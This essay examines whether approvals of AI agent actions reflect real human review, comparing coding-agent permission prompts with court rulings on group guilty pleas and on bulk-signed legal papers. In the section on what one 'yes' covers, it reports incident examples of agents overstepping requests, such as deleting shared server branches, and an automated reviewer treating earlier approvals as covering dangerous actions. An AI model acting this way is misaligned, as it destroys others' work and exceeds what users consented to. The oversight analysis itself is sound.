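# Rubber-stamp approval of AI agent actions and how to tell whether a person reviewed each one

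## What a person approves when approving an agent's action

A rubber-stamp approval is one given without examining the thing approved. In an individual review, by contrast, a person examines one particular item with enough understanding to refuse it for a reason. The difference has become a practical problem for people who work with AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that act through software tools, for example by running a command, changing a file or sending an email. Many agents stop before certain actions and display a permission prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action. The software may then store an approval record of who decided, when, what the screen showed and what the answer was. Organisations later point to such records as proof that a human oversaw the agent, but a rubber stamp and an individual review can leave identical records.

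### One task, prompt by prompt

Suppose a developer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug in how a web shop calculates delivery dates, and wants the fix pushed (uploaded) to the team's shared code repository. The session runs in Manual mode, in which Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

The agent first lists the project's folders, searches for the date function and opens the file that contains it. Claude Code treats commands such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep` as read-only, so it runs them without asking. The developer gets the first prompt when the agent proposes a change to the file, and can allow only this edit or allow edits until the session ends.

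Next the agent proposes to run the project's tests. The prompt has the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that carries out typed commands). Below the title stand a short description, "Run the test suite", the command itself, `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can choose among four answers:

- "Yes" runs the command this once. The developer can attach a comment, but Claude Code delivers it to the model only after the command has run, so a comment such as "only on the test database" comes too late to act as a condition.
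- "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *" runs the command and saves a rule in a settings file. The asterisk stands for any text, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository.
- "Yes, and switch to auto mode" runs the command and hands most later decisions to automated review, in which a model allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person.
- "No" stops the command. If the developer adds a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and carries on with the task; without a comment, the agent's turn ends.

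After the tests pass, the agent proposes one last command line that commits the fix and pushes it. The developer approves it at a third prompt, and the fix goes to the shared repository.

That task took three human decisions, but the number depends largely on settings. In Claude Code's auto mode, the same task would normally run from start to finish without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default for several subscription plans from 14 August, and Anthropic has since extended the change to interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the "Auto" preset in its coding agent, Codex, lets the agent read and edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but prompts the user when a command needs the network or an edit falls outside that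 folder.

| Step | Claude Code, Manual mode | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, "Auto" preset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read project files | no prompt | no prompt | no prompt |
| Edit a project file | prompt | no prompt | no prompt |
| Run the tests | prompt | a model checks the command | no prompt; the command runs without network access |
| Record and push the change | prompt | a model checks the command and by default allows it | prompt |

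Someone who hears that "a human approved the agent's work" on this bug therefore has to find out which product ran, and in which mode, to know what the person approved.

### What one "yes" can cover

A plain "Yes" to `npm test` is a per-action approval: one human decision for each proposed action. Other forms stretch a single decision further.

A person who approves a plan makes one decision about a described course of action before the agent starts it. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the code and writes a plan, such as "correct the date function, add a test for leap years, run all tests", and normally leaves the source files alone until the developer accepts. The usual options include two ways to accept. One keeps a prompt for every edit, and the other starts auto mode, which removes most later prompts with the same keystroke. In either case, the developer has approved only a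 description of the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and they count this among the shortcuts that weaken oversight.

In batch approval, one human decision covers many listed actions or outputs. For example, a supervisor might click "approve all" on a list of forty replies that an agent has drafted to customers. Bundled actions don't always get batch approval. LangChain's software for building agents lets an agent put several paused actions into one request, but each action still requires its own decision to approve, edit or reject it.

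A blanket approval is a single decision that covers future actions nobody yet knows. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, lets a user approve a tool for the rest of the session. In GitHub's example, the agent asks to run `rm ./this-file.txt`, which deletes one file. A user who chooses the session-wide option also allows the agent to run `rm -rf ./*`, which deletes everything in the folder, without another prompt. According to GitHub, this choice also automatically approves any parallel requests of the same type that are already waiting. Claude Code's saved rules are narrower, because it offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can display everything the rule would allow. But a developer who accepts `npm test *` still approves commands that the agent has not yet written.

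People also approve finished outputs, after an agent has done the work but before it takes effect. In software, the output is usually a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that colleagues examine before merging it into the shared code. When Copilot finishes a coding task, it opens a pull request and requests a review. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that in repositories that require approvals, approval from the person Copilot asks does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve. The code can also change after someone approves it. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that if a pull request changes significantly, a reviewer can dismiss the earlier review, and the changed version then needs a new one. Outside software, the output may be a drafted decision, such as a rejection letter that a recruitment tool has prepared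 and a recruiter confirms.

None of these forms makes the original request an approval of every step that follows from it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of overreach, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked for, adapted from the company's internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected a set by pattern and issued a command to delete them. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else. Both users had asked for something close to what the agent did, which makes it easy to misjudge what they had consented to. Anthropic found that when its automated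 reviewer missed a dangerous action, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly accepted an earlier remark or approval as covering the action. Auto mode's current rules are stricter about this than many people would be. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) does not lift a block; the user must also name the branch, and the permission normally covers one action.

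### Four claims inside "a human approved it"

The sentence "a human approved it" can make any of four claims, and a speaker rarely specifies which.

1. *Authority*: a person who was entitled to approve gave the answer.
2. *Presentation*: the particular item was in front of that person at the time.
3. *Understanding*: the person knew what the item would do.
4. *Judgement*: the person weighed the item and could have refused it.

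A variation on the branch incident shows how each can hold while the next fails. Suppose the agent deletes twenty branches from the shared server while colleagues are still working on three of them. The record of the deletion reads "approved by", followed by the developer's name.

In one version of events, the developer had saved a rule the week before that let any command beginning with `git push` run without a prompt. She was thinking of uploads, but Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, also uses `git push` with `--delete` added to delete branches from a server. She had the authority to approve commands, but the deletion ran under her rule without ever appearing on her screen.

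Without the saved rule, the prompt appears and the developer reads the command, which selects branches by a pattern instead of listing their names. She mistakes it for a cleanup of her own machine and answers "Yes". Her approval meets the conditions of authority and presentation, but not understanding. Approval of `npm test` can fail in the same way, because the command runs whatever script the project's configuration file assigns to that name, and an agent with permission to edit files may have changed the script a minute earlier.

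Understanding an action does not guarantee judgement. Suppose a developer has seen the full list of branches that an agent's command would delete, and knows that three of them are in use. She may still press "Yes" without weighing the deletion, out of habit, because she has pressed it at every prompt that morning. Or she may think carefully about the deletion but be unable to stop it, because her manager has ordered the clean-up and will approve the command himself if she declines.

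All four claims are true if she checks the list, has the agent take the three branches off it, and approves deleting the rest, when she could have stopped the deletion altogether. She could still be wrong about one of the seventeen, because the claims only describe how she reached her decision, and even a careful reviewer with full authority sometimes makes a bad one.

It is also possible that none of the four holds. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting, off by default, that counts an AI reviewer's approval toward the number a repository requires. A repository with that setting can show a pull request as approved when the approval came from a model, so anyone who relies on the approved status has to check first that a person gave the approval.

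### Why the difference matters

People rely on approvals for three purposes: to prevent harm, to assign responsibility and to satisfy rules. The purposes call for different claims.

A person's authority to approve actions does very little on its own to prevent harm. An approval step stops a dangerous action only if someone sees the action, recognises the danger and answers "No", which requires presentation, understanding and judgement together. Mitchell and colleagues write that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, but the company suspects that many users click by reflex. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many approval requests, is one reason a process can keep producing authorised approvals long after it has stopped preventing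 much harm.

Authority alone is enough to make the developer responsible for letting the agent delete branches without asking, because she saved the rule that allowed it. Blaming her for destroying a colleague's work is fair only if she was shown the deletion and had the means to see what it would do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, whom developers and guidelines urge to review and double-check, while the mechanisms for doing so effectively are "virtually absent". If they are right, an approval record often assigns responsibility to the person who had the least chance of understanding the action. Developers of agents would reply that the user knows the project and its purpose best. That reply is somewhat persuasive for a command such as `npm test`, but much less so for one whose effects the prompt does not display.

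Whether an approval satisfies a rule depends on the rule's wording. If a repository requires two approvals before a merge, two eligible reviewers can meet the requirement by clicking, whatever they read. Data protection law is stricter about decisions that concern people. The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, has long told organisations that human involvement must be active and not a token gesture or "rubber stamp", and Parliament has since written "meaningful human involvement" into the law. The regulator's test is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. California's privacy regulations contain a similar test. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a law firm's summary, lists three conditions for "human involvement":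 the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who has that authority but confirms drafted rejections without opening them meets only the third condition, even if her name is on every letter.

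## What courts held about a collective "yes" in group guilty pleas

Between 2009 and 2013, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Arizona and other western states, issued five published decisions on group plea hearings near the Mexican border. At these hearings, one judge would take guilty pleas from fifty or more defendants in a single session. The appeals court had to decide what a recorded "yes" proves when dozens of people say it together.

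### Rule 11 and Operation Streamline

Most federal defendants plead guilty, which means giving up the right to a trial. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs how judges accept those pleas. Under the text in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, the court "must address the defendant personally in open court", inform the defendant of matters including the right to a jury trial, the nature of the charge and the maximum penalty, and "determine that the defendant understands" them. The judge must also establish that the plea is voluntary, with no force or threats behind it, and that it has a factual basis. Rule 11 is mostly about two of the four things that "a human approved it" can mean, understanding and judgement, and it requires the judge to check both before accepting the plea.

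Operation Streamline made that hard. *Theatrical Justice* (Kessler, 2024), an undergraduate thesis that draws on court visits and interviews with defence lawyers, explains that before the operation began, the authorities usually let first-time border crossers return voluntarily or dealt with them in civil proceedings. From 2005 prosecutors charged far more of them with illegal entry, a crime that carries up to six months in prison for a first offence. In Tucson, Arizona, the Border Patrol brought 50 to 100 people a day before one magistrate judge, a junior federal judge who handles minor offences. A single hearing combined their first appearance, plea and sentence. The government told the Ninth Circuit that the Tucson court had handled 25,000 of these cases in twelve months.

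### Five decisions on the mass hearings

The first decision concerned two days in March 2008, when Magistrate Judge Jennifer Guerin took pleas from 47 people on the first day and 50 on the second. She explained their rights to the whole room through an interpreter and asked after each point whether everyone understood. She had told them to answer loudly, because she could not accept a plea if she heard no response. The transcript records the replies as a "General yes response". At one point she said she was not hearing everybody and repeated the question, and the transcript records another general yes. After the roll call, she asked each person individually only how they pleaded before she accepted the pleas.

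In *United States v. Roblero-Solis* (2009), Judge Noonan called the shortcut understandable but held that it broke Rule 11. The government had argued that "personally" required only that the judge speak in person and address the defendant rather than the lawyer. Noonan read the word as also requiring speech from one person to another. The judge taking the pleas, however conscientious, could not have detected "a mute response offered in the midst of a medley of voices".

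The government also cited three decisions in which other federal appeals courts had let judges address several defendants together. One involved two defendants, another three, and the last a small group whose exact size Noonan could not tell. In each case, the defendants faced charges over the same conspiracy. Noonan accepted that the rule was flexible enough for such groups, but the Tucson defendants had no connection to each other, and there were far more of them.

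The court still upheld the convictions of all six defendants who had appealed. Their lawyer had asked for individual questions, but on the first day he did not object again after Guerin asked his clients some extra questions. On the second day, Guerin responded to his objection by questioning the lawyer himself about his clients, and he let the matter drop. The court therefore treated the objections as abandoned and applied the "plain error" test. Under that test, each defendant had to show a reasonable probability that he or she would not have pleaded guilty without the error, and none had tried to do so.

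At another Tucson hearing the day after that ruling, the magistrate judge said he would take it to heart and changed the procedure. He still explained the rights to all 67 defendants at once, but then called them forward one at a time. He asked each whether they understood the charge, its elements, the maximum penalty and their rights, whether they gave up those rights, and whether the alleged facts were true. In *United States v. Escamilla-Rojas* (2011), Judge O'Scannlain wrote that a group explanation followed by individual questions may satisfy Rule 11. It didn't in this case, because Ameyalli Escamilla was questioned nearly two hours after the explanation and might have struggled to recall what she had heard translated through headphones. O'Scannlain suggested that asking individual questions right after each explanation, or adding a written form, might have eased the concern. The court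 found the error harmless and upheld her conviction.

In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Diaz-Ramirez*, also from 2011, two defendants relied on the Constitution instead of Rule 11. Magistrate Judge Bernardo Velasco had told a group of 67 to answer audibly and not to rely on their neighbours, and the transcript again shows general yes answers. The defendants argued that nobody could tell whether they had understood him or whether the other voices had drowned them out. The court agreed that there was "some doubt", but held that due process sets a "much lower bar" than Rule 11, requiring only some affirmative evidence that the plea was knowing and voluntary. The two had lawyers, the judge had told them their rights and invited questions, and they did not deny having answered yes. A collective answer that fails Rule 11 can therefore still help to satisfy due process.

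Gilberto Aguilar-Vera's hearing shows how a shared explanation can mislead people even when each later answers alone. The magistrate judge addressed 69 defendants together, although some had plea agreements and some faced an additional felony charge. She then said the "next groups" would receive only fines unless she told their lawyers otherwise. Aguilar-Vera was in the first group whose members risked prison, and she did not tell him so. About an hour later, she asked him individually whether he understood his rights, the charge and the penalties, and he said yes. His lawyer asked her to determine that the plea was voluntary. She replied "I will do that, sir" but never asked Aguilar-Vera about it. In *United States v. Aguilar-Vera* (2012), Judge Bea found that the magistrate judge had broken Rule 11 on both understanding and voluntariness, but the court again let the conviction stand because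 the errors were harmless.

The first case the government lost was that of Delcia Arqueta-Ramos. Her hearing was on 29 December 2009, four weeks after Noonan's ruling. The magistrate judge refused her request for a separate hearing. After explaining the rights to 63 people together, the judge called those without plea agreements forward in groups of five. Arqueta-Ramos's group heard ten questions, and the transcript records every reply as "All answer yes" or "All answer no". The judge then asked her how she pleaded, and she said "Guilty".

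In *United States v. Delcia Arqueta-Ramos* (2013), Judge Paez held that questioning five unconnected people together could not replace questioning each of them. This went further than the earlier case law required. Noonan had contrasted the general yes with a point at which Guerin questioned four defendants together and the transcript recorded answers from "All". With five people, rather than a larger group, a judge is more likely to notice that someone has kept quiet. Paez still found that nobody had asked Arqueta-Ramos herself whether she understood her rights, and the court vacated her conviction.

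### How much weight a collective answer carries

After the court found the error, the government could have saved the conviction by showing that Arqueta-Ramos would have pleaded guilty anyway. It tried to show this with four kinds of evidence that had counted against Escamilla.

What a defendant tells the judge when pleading guilty normally carries great weight. Escamilla had answered each question alone, but Arqueta-Ramos had personally told the judge only that she was guilty. Paez gave "only minimal weight" to her part in the collective answers, because nobody could tell how confidently she had replied or whether the judge would have noticed if she had missed a question. The court also trusts a defendant's statements less when the judge asking the questions is breaking the rule.

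The government next pointed out that Arqueta-Ramos had never said she had a question. O'Scannlain had counted Escamilla's silence against her, but in Escamilla's case the judge was speaking to her alone. Arqueta-Ramos could have stood up during the general explanation, in a room with more than sixty other defendants. When her group of five came forward, the judge offered no clear opportunity for questions until after she had accepted the pleas. Silence is evidence of understanding only if the person had a practical chance to speak up. At the roll call that day, when the judge addressed defendants by name, she set aside three who spoke little Spanish, and she later dismissed their cases because they could not understand their lawyer. If they had stayed in the group, the transcript might well have recorded the same "all answer yes" for them.

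The lawyer's assurances did not help the government either. Arqueta-Ramos's lawyer had said that he had enough time with her, and had joined the other lawyers in answering "yes" when the judge asked whether their clients understood their rights. Paez replied that a lawyer's belief reveals little about what he told his client, and that the court needs to know what the defendant understood. He gave some weight to the statement by Escamilla's lawyer because it was specific about what he had told his client. That lawyer had told the court that he and Escamilla had met and that he had explained the proceedings to her in full.

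Finally, the government noted that Arqueta-Ramos had never claimed she would have pleaded differently. Paez agreed that such a claim would have been persuasive, but Arqueta-Ramos did not have to make it. Because she had objected in time, the government had to prove that the error was harmless. Paez wrote that with so little evidence either way, "the burden of proof becomes dispositive".

| Case | Questions about rights | Who had to prove what | Result |
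|---|---|---|---|
| Roblero-Solis | to 47 and 50 people together | defendants, that they would probably have pleaded differently | convictions stand |
| Escamilla-Rojas | to her alone, nearly two hours later | government, that she would have pleaded guilty anyway | conviction stands |
| Diaz-Ramirez | to 67 people together | defendants, that they would probably have pleaded differently | convictions stand |
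| Aguilar-Vera | to him alone, about an hour later | government, that the plea was knowing and voluntary | conviction stands |
| Arqueta-Ramos | to five people together | government, that she would have pleaded guilty anyway | conviction vacated |

The transcript contains no evidence that Arqueta-Ramos understood less than the defendants of March 2008, and her collective answers were arguably a little clearer than theirs. She won because her lawyer had preserved the objection, which left the government with the burden of resolving the uncertainty. The government could meet the same burden for Escamilla and Aguilar-Vera because their records contained individual answers.

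### Polling jurors one at a time

American courts had met a similar problem with juries. If either side asks after a verdict, *Rule 31* of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires the court to "poll the jurors individually" to confirm that they all agree. Before 1998 the rule did not specify a method, so judges could ask the whole jury at once. According to the committee's notes to *Rule 31* (2013), asking everyone together saves little time, and a juror whom the others have pressured into agreement may not speak up when the group answers together. Individual answers also discourage later claims that someone gave in to pressure.

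In 2023, the First Circuit held in *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sargent* that a defendant was entitled to a new trial because the judge had refused to poll the jury. The defendant did not have to show that any juror disagreed with the verdict. At the end of the ten-day civil trial in Massachusetts, the clerk had asked the jurors whether this was their verdict, and they answered "Yes" in unison. The defendant's lawyer asked for a poll, but the judge refused because, as he later admitted, he did not know the rule. The appeals court relied on its own earlier criminal ruling, *Miranda v. United States* (1958), which is not the famous *Miranda* case about police warnings. Some state courts order an automatic retrial only in criminal cases.

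The remedy is much stronger than the one most of the Tucson defendants received, but the polling rule has a gap that matters for batch approval. Each juror must answer separately, but the judge decides whether to take a separate answer on each charge or each defendant, so a juror may confirm several findings with one word. The risk is lower because the jury has already deliberated on those findings. In *Sargent*, the clerk had read out every question on the verdict form, with the jury's answer, before asking for the collective "yes".

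### After the hearings changed

The rulings changed practice unevenly. Guerin told the U.S. Sentencing Commission that all the magistrate judges had reviewed their procedures after *Roblero-Solis* (*Guerin Testimony*, 2010). Juan Rocha, a federal public defender in Arizona, told Kessler that many judges had ignored the decision. The hearings partly support both accounts. One Tucson judge began questioning people individually the day after the decision, while another was still accepting answers from groups of five at the end of the month.

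After the 2013 decision, KPBS's *Appeals Court Mandates Change To Mass Hearings For Border Crossers* (2013) reported that courts in Tucson and Yuma would have to question every defendant individually, while courts in Texas and New Mexico, which are outside the Ninth Circuit, were not bound by the ruling. Group hearings continued both inside and outside the circuit. KNPR (2017) described an Operation Streamline court with 57 defendants on one weekday. In 2018 a photograph from a Texas courthouse showed 37 people in handcuffs at a hearing where, as Kessler recounts, the defendants were still expected to answer the judge in unison. She also mentions a judge who said he had just dealt with 35 defendants when there had been 40.

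San Diego adopted Streamline in 2018. Within two months, judges there stopped accepting guilty pleas on the day of a defendant's first appearance (The Intercept, 2018). The pandemic halted the programme in March 2020. In the group hearings that later replaced it in Tucson, prosecutors charge people with both a felony and illegal entry, and usually drop the felony in return for a guilty plea to illegal entry. The caseload that led to the shortcuts persists. KGUN 9's *271 people charged in Arizona in weeklong immigration enforcement operation* (2026) reported 113 illegal-entry cases and 137 re-entry cases in one week.

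Kessler watched three days of the newer hearings in Tucson, where defendants were questioned individually, and all 57 answered "yes" to every question about their plea. Jon Sands, Arizona's federal public defender, had welcomed the 2013 ruling, but he told her of the hearings, "It's a script…it's a theater." The uniform answers are hard to interpret because almost everyone wanted the lesser charge and may have understood it well. Kessler also watched only one judge and had no comparison group of people who pleaded alone.

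A 2019 survey by Irvine and colleagues, whose figures Kessler reports, comes closer to measuring understanding. Of 46 people who had been through Streamline, about nine had understood that pleading guilty would result in a conviction, and about 17 that it would lead to deportation. Twenty-one did not remember at least one of the standard questions. The sample is small, and memory is unreliable, particularly after a day like that in court. Even so, the gap between these answers and the collective "yes" in court is too wide for forgetting alone to explain.

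The most important later ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Fuentes-Galvez* from 2020, which concerned a felony plea at a hearing with only two defendants. The judge, Velasco, had boasted in 2014 of getting through a hearing of 70 people in 30 minutes, about 26 seconds each. In this case, he put several trial rights into one sentence and ended with "Do you understand this, gentlemen?" Juan Fuentes-Galvez told him that he was pleading voluntarily. Velasco did not ask about threats or promises, or about anything that might affect Fuentes-Galvez's competence. Fuentes-Galvez had little schooling and a history of mental illness and substance abuse, and was taking several medications.

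No one had objected, so he had to meet the same burden that the defendants in *Roblero-Solis* had failed to meet. He met it, and the court reversed the conviction. The judges declined to rule on the shared explanation of rights, so the law on group questions remained as it was after Arqueta-Ramos's case. The decision adds that an individual "yes" may also prove too little if the question wasn't detailed enough for the person answering it. The court repeated an earlier explanation that Rule 11 was meant to spare judges from "retrograde mind reading", the attempt to work out afterwards what someone had understood.

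### From group pleas to batch approval

Anyone who relies on the record of a batch approval may have to attempt the same thing. None of these judges discussed software. The comparison with batch approval is the author's own and has no legal force, but it helps show what a shared answer can prove.

When the supervisor approves forty customer replies with one click, the software may store forty entries, each with her name and the word "approved". In Tucson, many defendants answered one question together, and the doubt was whether a particular defendant had answered at all. The supervisor did answer, but for forty replies at once, and she may never have looked at reply 23. Noonan's worry about the silent defendant also applies to the unread reply, although a defendant can stand up to object.

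Paez's "minimal weight" applies here with little change. An auditor who counts forty entries from one click as forty reviews is counting one piece of evidence forty times. The click has some advantages over a group answer in court. The supervisor knows the business, reads the language and does not face prison, so she may well understand a reply she has read, but these advantages don't apply to a reply she skipped.

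The absence of refusals should be interpreted as cautiously as Arqueta-Ramos's silence. If the screen offers only "approve all" and "cancel", the supervisor must hold up thirty-nine good replies to stop a bad one, so not cancelling is weak evidence that she found any particular reply acceptable. If she can open and reject each reply separately, leaving one in the batch is somewhat stronger evidence, provided she opened it.

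Someone else's assurance has a different role in approving an agent's actions than it had in court. Suppose the agent attaches a note to the batch saying, "All replies are routine delivery updates." The note cannot show that the supervisor understood reply 23, just as the lawyer's "yes" could not show what Arqueta-Ramos knew. It may also be wrong about some of the replies, as the general statement about fines was for Aguilar-Vera's group. But a reliable check by another person or a separate model could stop a harmful reply from going out. Such a check does not help under Rule 11, which is meant to protect the person who says yes. Approval of an agent's actions often exists to protect others, in this case the customers, who benefit from a good check whoever makes it. However, the organisation cannot cite that check as the supervisor's own review.

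The supervisor's review protects other people, so the requirement to ask an individual question each time does not generally apply to her. A judge could not question eight of forty defendants and infer that the rest understood, because each is giving up their own rights. The supervisor may reasonably read eight of forty low-risk replies and release the batch if mistakes are rare and easy to correct. She should then record that she read eight, since claiming forty individual reviews would be misleading.

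The test for harmless error also changes when the approval is of an AI agent's actions. The court asked whether Escamilla herself would have made the same choice after a proper explanation. But if a careless batch approval sends a customer someone else's address, the supervisor's statement that she would have approved it anyway doesn't show that the error was harmless to the customer. It may even make matters worse, since it suggests that her review would not have caught the mistake. A more useful test is whether a competent person who had read that reply would have stopped it.

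The courts' approach to the burden of proof is harder to apply to AI approvals. The Ninth Circuit placed the burden on defendants who had failed to object, partly to make people raise problems while a judge could still fix them. Customers are not present when the supervisor clicks, so they have no chance to object. The organisation designed the screen and keeps the records, so it is fairer for the organisation to have to show that a review took place when it cites the approval. This is an argument about fairness, not a rule of law, and a contract or regulation may assign the burden differently. Even so, a doubtful record may count against whoever set up the approvals.

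The allowance for small groups of connected defendants has a counterpart in approving agent actions. If an agent renames one function across twelve files, a developer who understands the change and can see all twelve places may sensibly give one answer for all of them. If the batch also includes a deletion and a message to a client, the actions are no longer connected, and a developer who understands the renaming has learned nothing about the other two.

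## When the law treats a signature as review

In the Tucson hearings, nobody could tell which defendants had answered. A signature usually shows who answered, but not whether that person examined what they signed. In some areas of law, judges ask what the signer read and knew, while in others the signature counts even if the signer read nothing. Most of these doctrines are older than AI agents, and many are American, but they show when an approval record is likely to survive a challenge.

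### Lawyers who sign for debt collectors

The closest legal match to rubber-stamp approval is in debt collection. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids collectors to use false or misleading means to collect a debt, such as falsely implying that a message comes from a lawyer. Courts have read this to require "meaningful attorney involvement". Even if the debt is real, a collection letter sent under a lawyer's name is misleading unless the lawyer has exercised professional judgement about that debtor.

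The leading case, *Clomon v. Jackson* (Cabranes, 1993), concerned a $9.42 magazine debt. The collection agency wrote to about a million debtors a year. Christ Clomon received five letters on the letterhead of Philip Jackson, the agency's part-time general counsel, each with a printed copy of his signature. Jackson had approved the wording of the form letters and the procedure for sending them, but he admitted that he had never seen Clomon's file or any letter addressed to her. The appeals court upheld the judgment against him, with $1,000 in damages, although the trial court had found no actual loss.

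The court held that a lawyer's signature implies an opinion about the individual debtor's case, and Jackson had formed none. He had given only a blanket approval, though he may have given it carefully.

A quick look at each file isn't enough. Judge McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, describes a 2002 case, *Nielson v. Dickerson*, in which a lawyer looked at nearly every debtor's data before the letters went out, perhaps for a few seconds each. The appeals court called this a "veneer" of compliance. The lawyer had only checked the data for errors and hadn't assessed whether anyone owed the money.

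McNulty's own case shows how such a review works. Midland Funding had bought Daniel Bock's credit card debt and sent his details electronically to the law firm Pressler and Pressler. Non-lawyer staff checked them for gaps. Software searched for deaths, bankruptcies and bad addresses. Other staff checked the deadline for suing, then generated a complaint from a standard form and put it in a queue for Ralph Gulko, the only lawyer in the process.

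Gulko had the draft complaint on one monitor and a summary of the data, with any warnings, on the other. If the two matched and he saw no warning, he typed "GD", for "good", which added his electronic signature and sent the complaint for filing. On 20 October 2011 he went through 673 complaints and approved 663. Computer records showed that he had Bock's file open for four seconds.

To decide what Gulko's signature implied, McNulty turned to the court rules on signing. One was Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which shares only its number with the rule on guilty pleas. Lawyers often sign court papers without considering what the act means, as Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes. New Jersey's version of the rule makes the signature a certificate that the signer has read the paper and made a reasonable inquiry. McNulty therefore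 held that a signed collection complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has:

1. drafted it or carefully reviewed it, and
2. made an inquiry, reasonable in the circumstances, that supports a good-faith belief in its factual and legal basis.

Gulko had done neither. Four seconds was too short for a careful reading, but the lack of time only partly explained the second failure. Nobody at the firm had looked at Bock's card agreement or at the document that supposedly transferred the debt to Midland, although the complaint began by alleging that Midland owned the account. McNulty wrote that he might have given the four seconds less weight if Gulko had learned the contents of those documents in some other way.

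The firm replied that the complaint's allegations were not false. McNulty considered this irrelevant because the misleading statement was the implied one about a lawyer's involvement. The firm also relied on its earlier checks. McNulty did not object to automation, but held that other people's preparation could not replace the signer's own review. The ten rejections did not make the process adequate either. They show that Gulko could refuse a complaint, but his review was designed to catch mismatched data and warnings, so a complaint with consistent data and no legal basis would have passed.

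The CFPB and FTC supported Bock on appeal, arguing that four seconds was too short "under any conceivable standard" (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case*, 2015). The case later depended on whether Bock had suffered a real enough injury to sue. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reported that the trial court found he had, and insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff* reports a second ruling in his favour.

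Courts have not settled how much review is enough. In *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* (2009), a New York judge required the lawyer to read at least the credit agreement and the client's collection files. McNulty, who discusses the case at length, preferred a general test that would leave the details to later cases. A large caseload alone does not prove that a lawyer failed to review each case. A Maryland judge dismissed a claim that relied on a lawyer's name appearing in some 11,668 other collection cases, because the debtor had alleged too little about how the firm reviewed them.

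A disclaimer may not help. In another case that McNulty cites, a law firm had printed on the back of its letter that no lawyer had reviewed the account. The appeals court held that the disclaimer had no effect because it contradicted the message on the front. An approval certificate that says "reviewed by" at the top and disclaims any review in the small print contains the same contradiction.

### Foreclosure affidavits signed in bulk

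A person who signs an affidavit, or sworn written statement, to support a foreclosure must have personal knowledge of the facts, usually from the lender's records. In 2010 Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified in a Maine foreclosure case brought in the name of Fannie Mae, the mortgage finance company. He said he signed thousands of documents a month. He checked the figures in the affidavits but did not read the rest, and he did not sign in front of the notary who certified his oath. Because of his testimony, the trial court set aside the judgment it had given Fannie Mae.

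Similar testimony emerged about other companies, and the practice became known as robo-signing. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion over this and other abuses. The settlement required people who signed affidavits to review the supporting records themselves.

In the debt-collection cases, judges had to work out what a lawyer's signature implied. Stephan's affidavits were more explicit because they stated that he had personal knowledge. The wording of an approval screen matters for the same reason, since a supervisor who clicks "Release" has claimed less than one who clicks "I have reviewed each reply".

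### Approving what someone has already done

The word "agent" has a narrower meaning in agency law than in software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from a summary of American case law that judges often rely on, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. Software is not a person, so agency law applies to an AI agent only by analogy.

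Under the doctrine of ratification, a principal who approves an agent's unauthorised act afterwards is bound as if the agent had been authorised from the start. The approval does not bind a principal who did not know the material facts, unless the principal was aware of not knowing them and approved anyway. DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its reporter, adds in *Ratification* that the approval must identify the conduct it covers, and that an open-ended approval is ineffective.

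Jury instructions contain the same requirement. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025) refers to a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. A principal can also ratify by conduct, for instance by keeping the proceeds of an unauthorised deal, but the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* quotes a court decision that requires the same knowledge in either case.

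Flemming Kristensen's lawsuit depended on what a company had known. In December 2011 he received an unwanted text message offering loans of up to $5,000. AC Referral had sent it to find customers for payday lenders, under a contract with Click Media, a marketing company. Kristensen argued that the lenders and marketing companies had ratified the illegal texts by accepting the customers the texts brought in.

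In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), Judge Ikuta rejected the claim. AC Referral had never acted for the lenders or claimed to, so the lenders had nothing to ratify. Click Media did have a contract with AC Referral, which permitted text marketing and required AC Referral to obey the law. But Kristensen had no evidence that Click Media knew of illegal texts or of anything that would lead a reasonable person to investigate, and text marketing was too common to count as a warning sign.

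Ikuta also explains when ignorance is no excuse, using an example from the Restatement. If a principal knows that his agent has bought a chandelier removed from an old building, and approves the purchase without inspecting the chandelier, he takes the risk that it needs expensive rewiring.

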